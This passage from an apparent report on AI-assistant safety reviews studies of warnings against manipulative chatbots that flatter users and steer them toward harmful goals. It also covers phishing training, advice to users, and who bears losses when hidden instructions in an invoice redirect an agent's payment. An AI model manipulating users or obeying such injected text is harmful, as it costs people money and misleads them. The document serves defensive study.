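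*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog placed beside a chat window. A separate model checked each reply for five manipulative patterns, such as flattery and bias towards a brand, and the dog barked when the model detected one. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used such patterns in ten of its 28 replies. The primary measure was how many of those ten replies people flagged as manipulative. A secondary measure, shown in the table, was how often people followed the chatbot's steering.

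| Group | Followed the steered advice |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no intervention. In the clearest example, the chatbot praised the more expensive and worse-rated of two hotels. Half of the people with no intervention chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning. Accepting a suggestion after a compliment is not always a mistake, so some of the overall drop may be plain wariness, though that explanation fits the hotel result less well.

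The written reply was supposed to make people think harder, but it showed no benefit over the simple warning. People also resisted without reporting that they had recognised anything. Across the study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't significantly change that. A test that only measures what people report noticing could therefore miss a warning that works.

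The warning system raised too many false alarms. In the group with the best result, it raised about four per person and missed about one of the ten manipulative replies, judged against the researchers' script. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore false. People tolerated this for half an hour, but they may not tolerate it over a year of use.

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran a larger experiment with 488 people. Each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen, and the chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. About half of them used DISARM, which interrupted once, after the chatbot's third reply, to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged suspicious replies, and users could click a tag to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden motive.

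Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. This was a medium-sized effect (0.50 standard deviations), and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for topic and starting belief.

The warnings also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.51 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and 5.02 without. Lower trust is appropriate when a chatbot is manipulative, but the experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the same warnings would make people reject good advice. By the end, when everyone had learned of the deception, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM.

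DISARM also took its warnings from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it planned to use, an advantage no real product would have. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Their result shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but nobody has yet built a detector that can supply them. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could reassure people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative system when they should leave.

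### What security training achieves

Employers often respond to phishing with training, but a large field study suggests that it helps little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds, which appeared when someone clicked a simulated phishing link.

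Trained employees failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The lure mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

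One reason is that few people did the training properly. In most cases, users spent less than a minute on the training page. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway.

The study concerned ordinary phishing, which gives people more clues than an assistant's summary does. Training on prompt injection might still teach people, for example, that an assistant can follow instructions in an email, which could affect what they connect to the assistant. It is unlikely to make them suspicious of every summary they read.

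### Which advice is worth following

The usual advice to users combines steps that keep working after they are set up once, even when the user is tired or busy, with steps that work only if the user pays attention at the right moment.

| Advice | What it does | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect accounts the assistant doesn't need | Reduces what an attacker can reach | A few minutes, now and then |
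| Use logged-out mode for research | Keeps accounts out of the task | One choice per task |
| Pay by credit card and switch on payment alerts | Makes recovery more likely | Setting up once |
| Refuse any "human check" that involves pasting a command | Stops many ClickFix attacks | Remembering one rule |
| Take phone numbers from a bank card or ticket | Avoids planted numbers | A small habit |
| Give narrow instructions | Makes an unrelated action easier to spot | Some thought at the start |
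| Read every confirmation in full | May stop a harmful action | Attention every time |
| Watch the agent while it uses a bank's site | May stop a harmful action | Unbroken attention |
| Inspect documents for hidden instructions | May expose an attack | Time and skill most people lack |

The first five rows are the most useful for an ordinary person because none of them requires the user to detect a well-made deception. They do take some effort, and Marcia Hannon's case shows that a phone number on a ticket can be out of service.

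The measures in the last three rows require vigilance that people rarely sustain. OpenAI compares watching an agent on a bank's site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The comparison also shows why the advice is weak, since people's attention drifts when a machine almost never needs them. Watch Mode can ensure that the tab is open, but not that anyone is reading it. Confirmations are still worth reading when money or private files are involved, and reading those is a good choice for users who can't manage more.

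### Who pays when a hijacked agent sends money

If an agent pays a thief because of instructions hidden in an invoice, the outcome under payment law in the US, the EU and the UK depends heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment. Lawmakers wrote these laws with human decisions in mind.

In the United States, Regulation E covers most consumer transfers by debit card or app. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. It limits the consumer's loss to $50 or $500 in most cases, depending on how quickly they report it, and the consumer's negligence doesn't raise those limits. But the definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave access to, unless that person obtained that access by fraud or robbery.

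A bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access, much like lending a debit card to a friend who overspends. The customer can reply that software isn't a person, and that the thief who caused the payment had no authority. The law's wording doesn't settle the dispute. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections murky, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

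Some banks have changed their contracts to hold customers responsible for their AI agents. According to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in November that Wells Fargo had also told customers they are responsible for their agents. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) makes customers responsible for transfer requests in their name "whether or not authorized".

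That clause applies only as far as the law permits, and federal law doesn't let consumers sign away the rights behind Regulation E. The clause may matter more for wire transfers, which the regulation largely excludes. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

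Under the EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is unauthorised if the payer didn't consent to it. The bank must then refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. A record showing that someone used the customer's login doesn't by itself prove consent.

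A user who lets an agent pay known suppliers has a good argument that this consent didn't extend to a thief's account. The argument is weaker if the user let the agent choose whom to pay. PSD2 has no general refund for people who approve a payment because of a scam. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules that would refund customers tricked by a criminal posing as their bank, but not those who pay a fake supplier's invoice.

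**United Kingdom.** British law has two routes to a refund, and a payment made by a hijacked agent could qualify for neither. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the London think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a very small business whose agent settles invoices under £1,000. Hidden text in one invoice changes the bank details. The bank may refuse the refund for unauthorised payments on the grounds that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent standing permission.

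The other route, compulsory since October 2024, is for people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. Its definition refers to deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived only software. If both arguments succeeded, the owner would lose a refund they could have received if the same invoice had fooled them in person. That result seems hard to justify. Regulators could close the gap by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

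### Who should carry the burden

The argument for making users bear losses is that they choose what to connect to their assistants. A bank sees a valid login and a payment, but not the conversation behind the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. If banks refunded every such loss, some users would connect their accounts carelessly, and dishonest ones could blame an agent for purchases they regretted.

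That argument justifies holding users responsible for reckless choices, such as giving a bank password to an unknown agent after a clear warning. It doesn't extend to attacks they couldn't prevent, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice, because holding them responsible wouldn't make the next attack less likely to succeed. Users in the EchoLeak case couldn't have done anything differently, and most people would miss the attacks that HAT-Lab's participants missed.

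The companies that make assistants are much better placed than users to prevent the loss. They decide what an assistant can do by default, who writes its confirmation messages and whether it can send data to a new address. They also see attacks on many users and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Nobody knows how to stop every injection, which is a reason to ship agents with narrow permissions. It doesn't justify making users, who have the least information, bear the loss when an agent fails.

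European law will soon put some pressure on the makers of AI assistants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It can require makers to compensate people for injuries and for destroyed or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a user whose agent paid a thief would have to seek compensation another way.

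Platforms that host lures, and search engines that sell adverts for them, should be held responsible for what they could reasonably check and for pages they leave up after someone reports them. Under the EU's agreed payment rules, for example, a platform that knew of fraudulent content and didn't remove it would have to compensate the bank that refunded the victim. It is uncertain whether the rules would cover a conversation shared on an AI company's site.

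Banks can delay a payment, question an unfamiliar recipient and sometimes recover the money, even though they didn't cause the hijacking. They can also block agents from accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that both banks and JPMorgan limited agents' access in October, and that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Human approval is a sensible safeguard if the request shows the real payee and amount. But banks had told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest, so safety may not be their only motive.

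When someone hijacks an AI assistant to steal money, the fairest arrangement would be for the bank to refund an honest customer first and then recover a share from the assistant's company. Britain already splits the cost of scam refunds between the sending and receiving banks. Including AI companies would require logs of what the user asked for and what the assistant read, and users would need some control over who sees them. It would also give those companies a financial reason to limit what their assistants can do by default. Small developers might struggle to afford it, and banks might still prefer to block AI agents, so a regulator would have to set caps and conditions.

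Refunds can't make leaked information private again, so nearly all of the protection for data has to come before a leak, from whoever decides what an assistant can read and where it can send that information.
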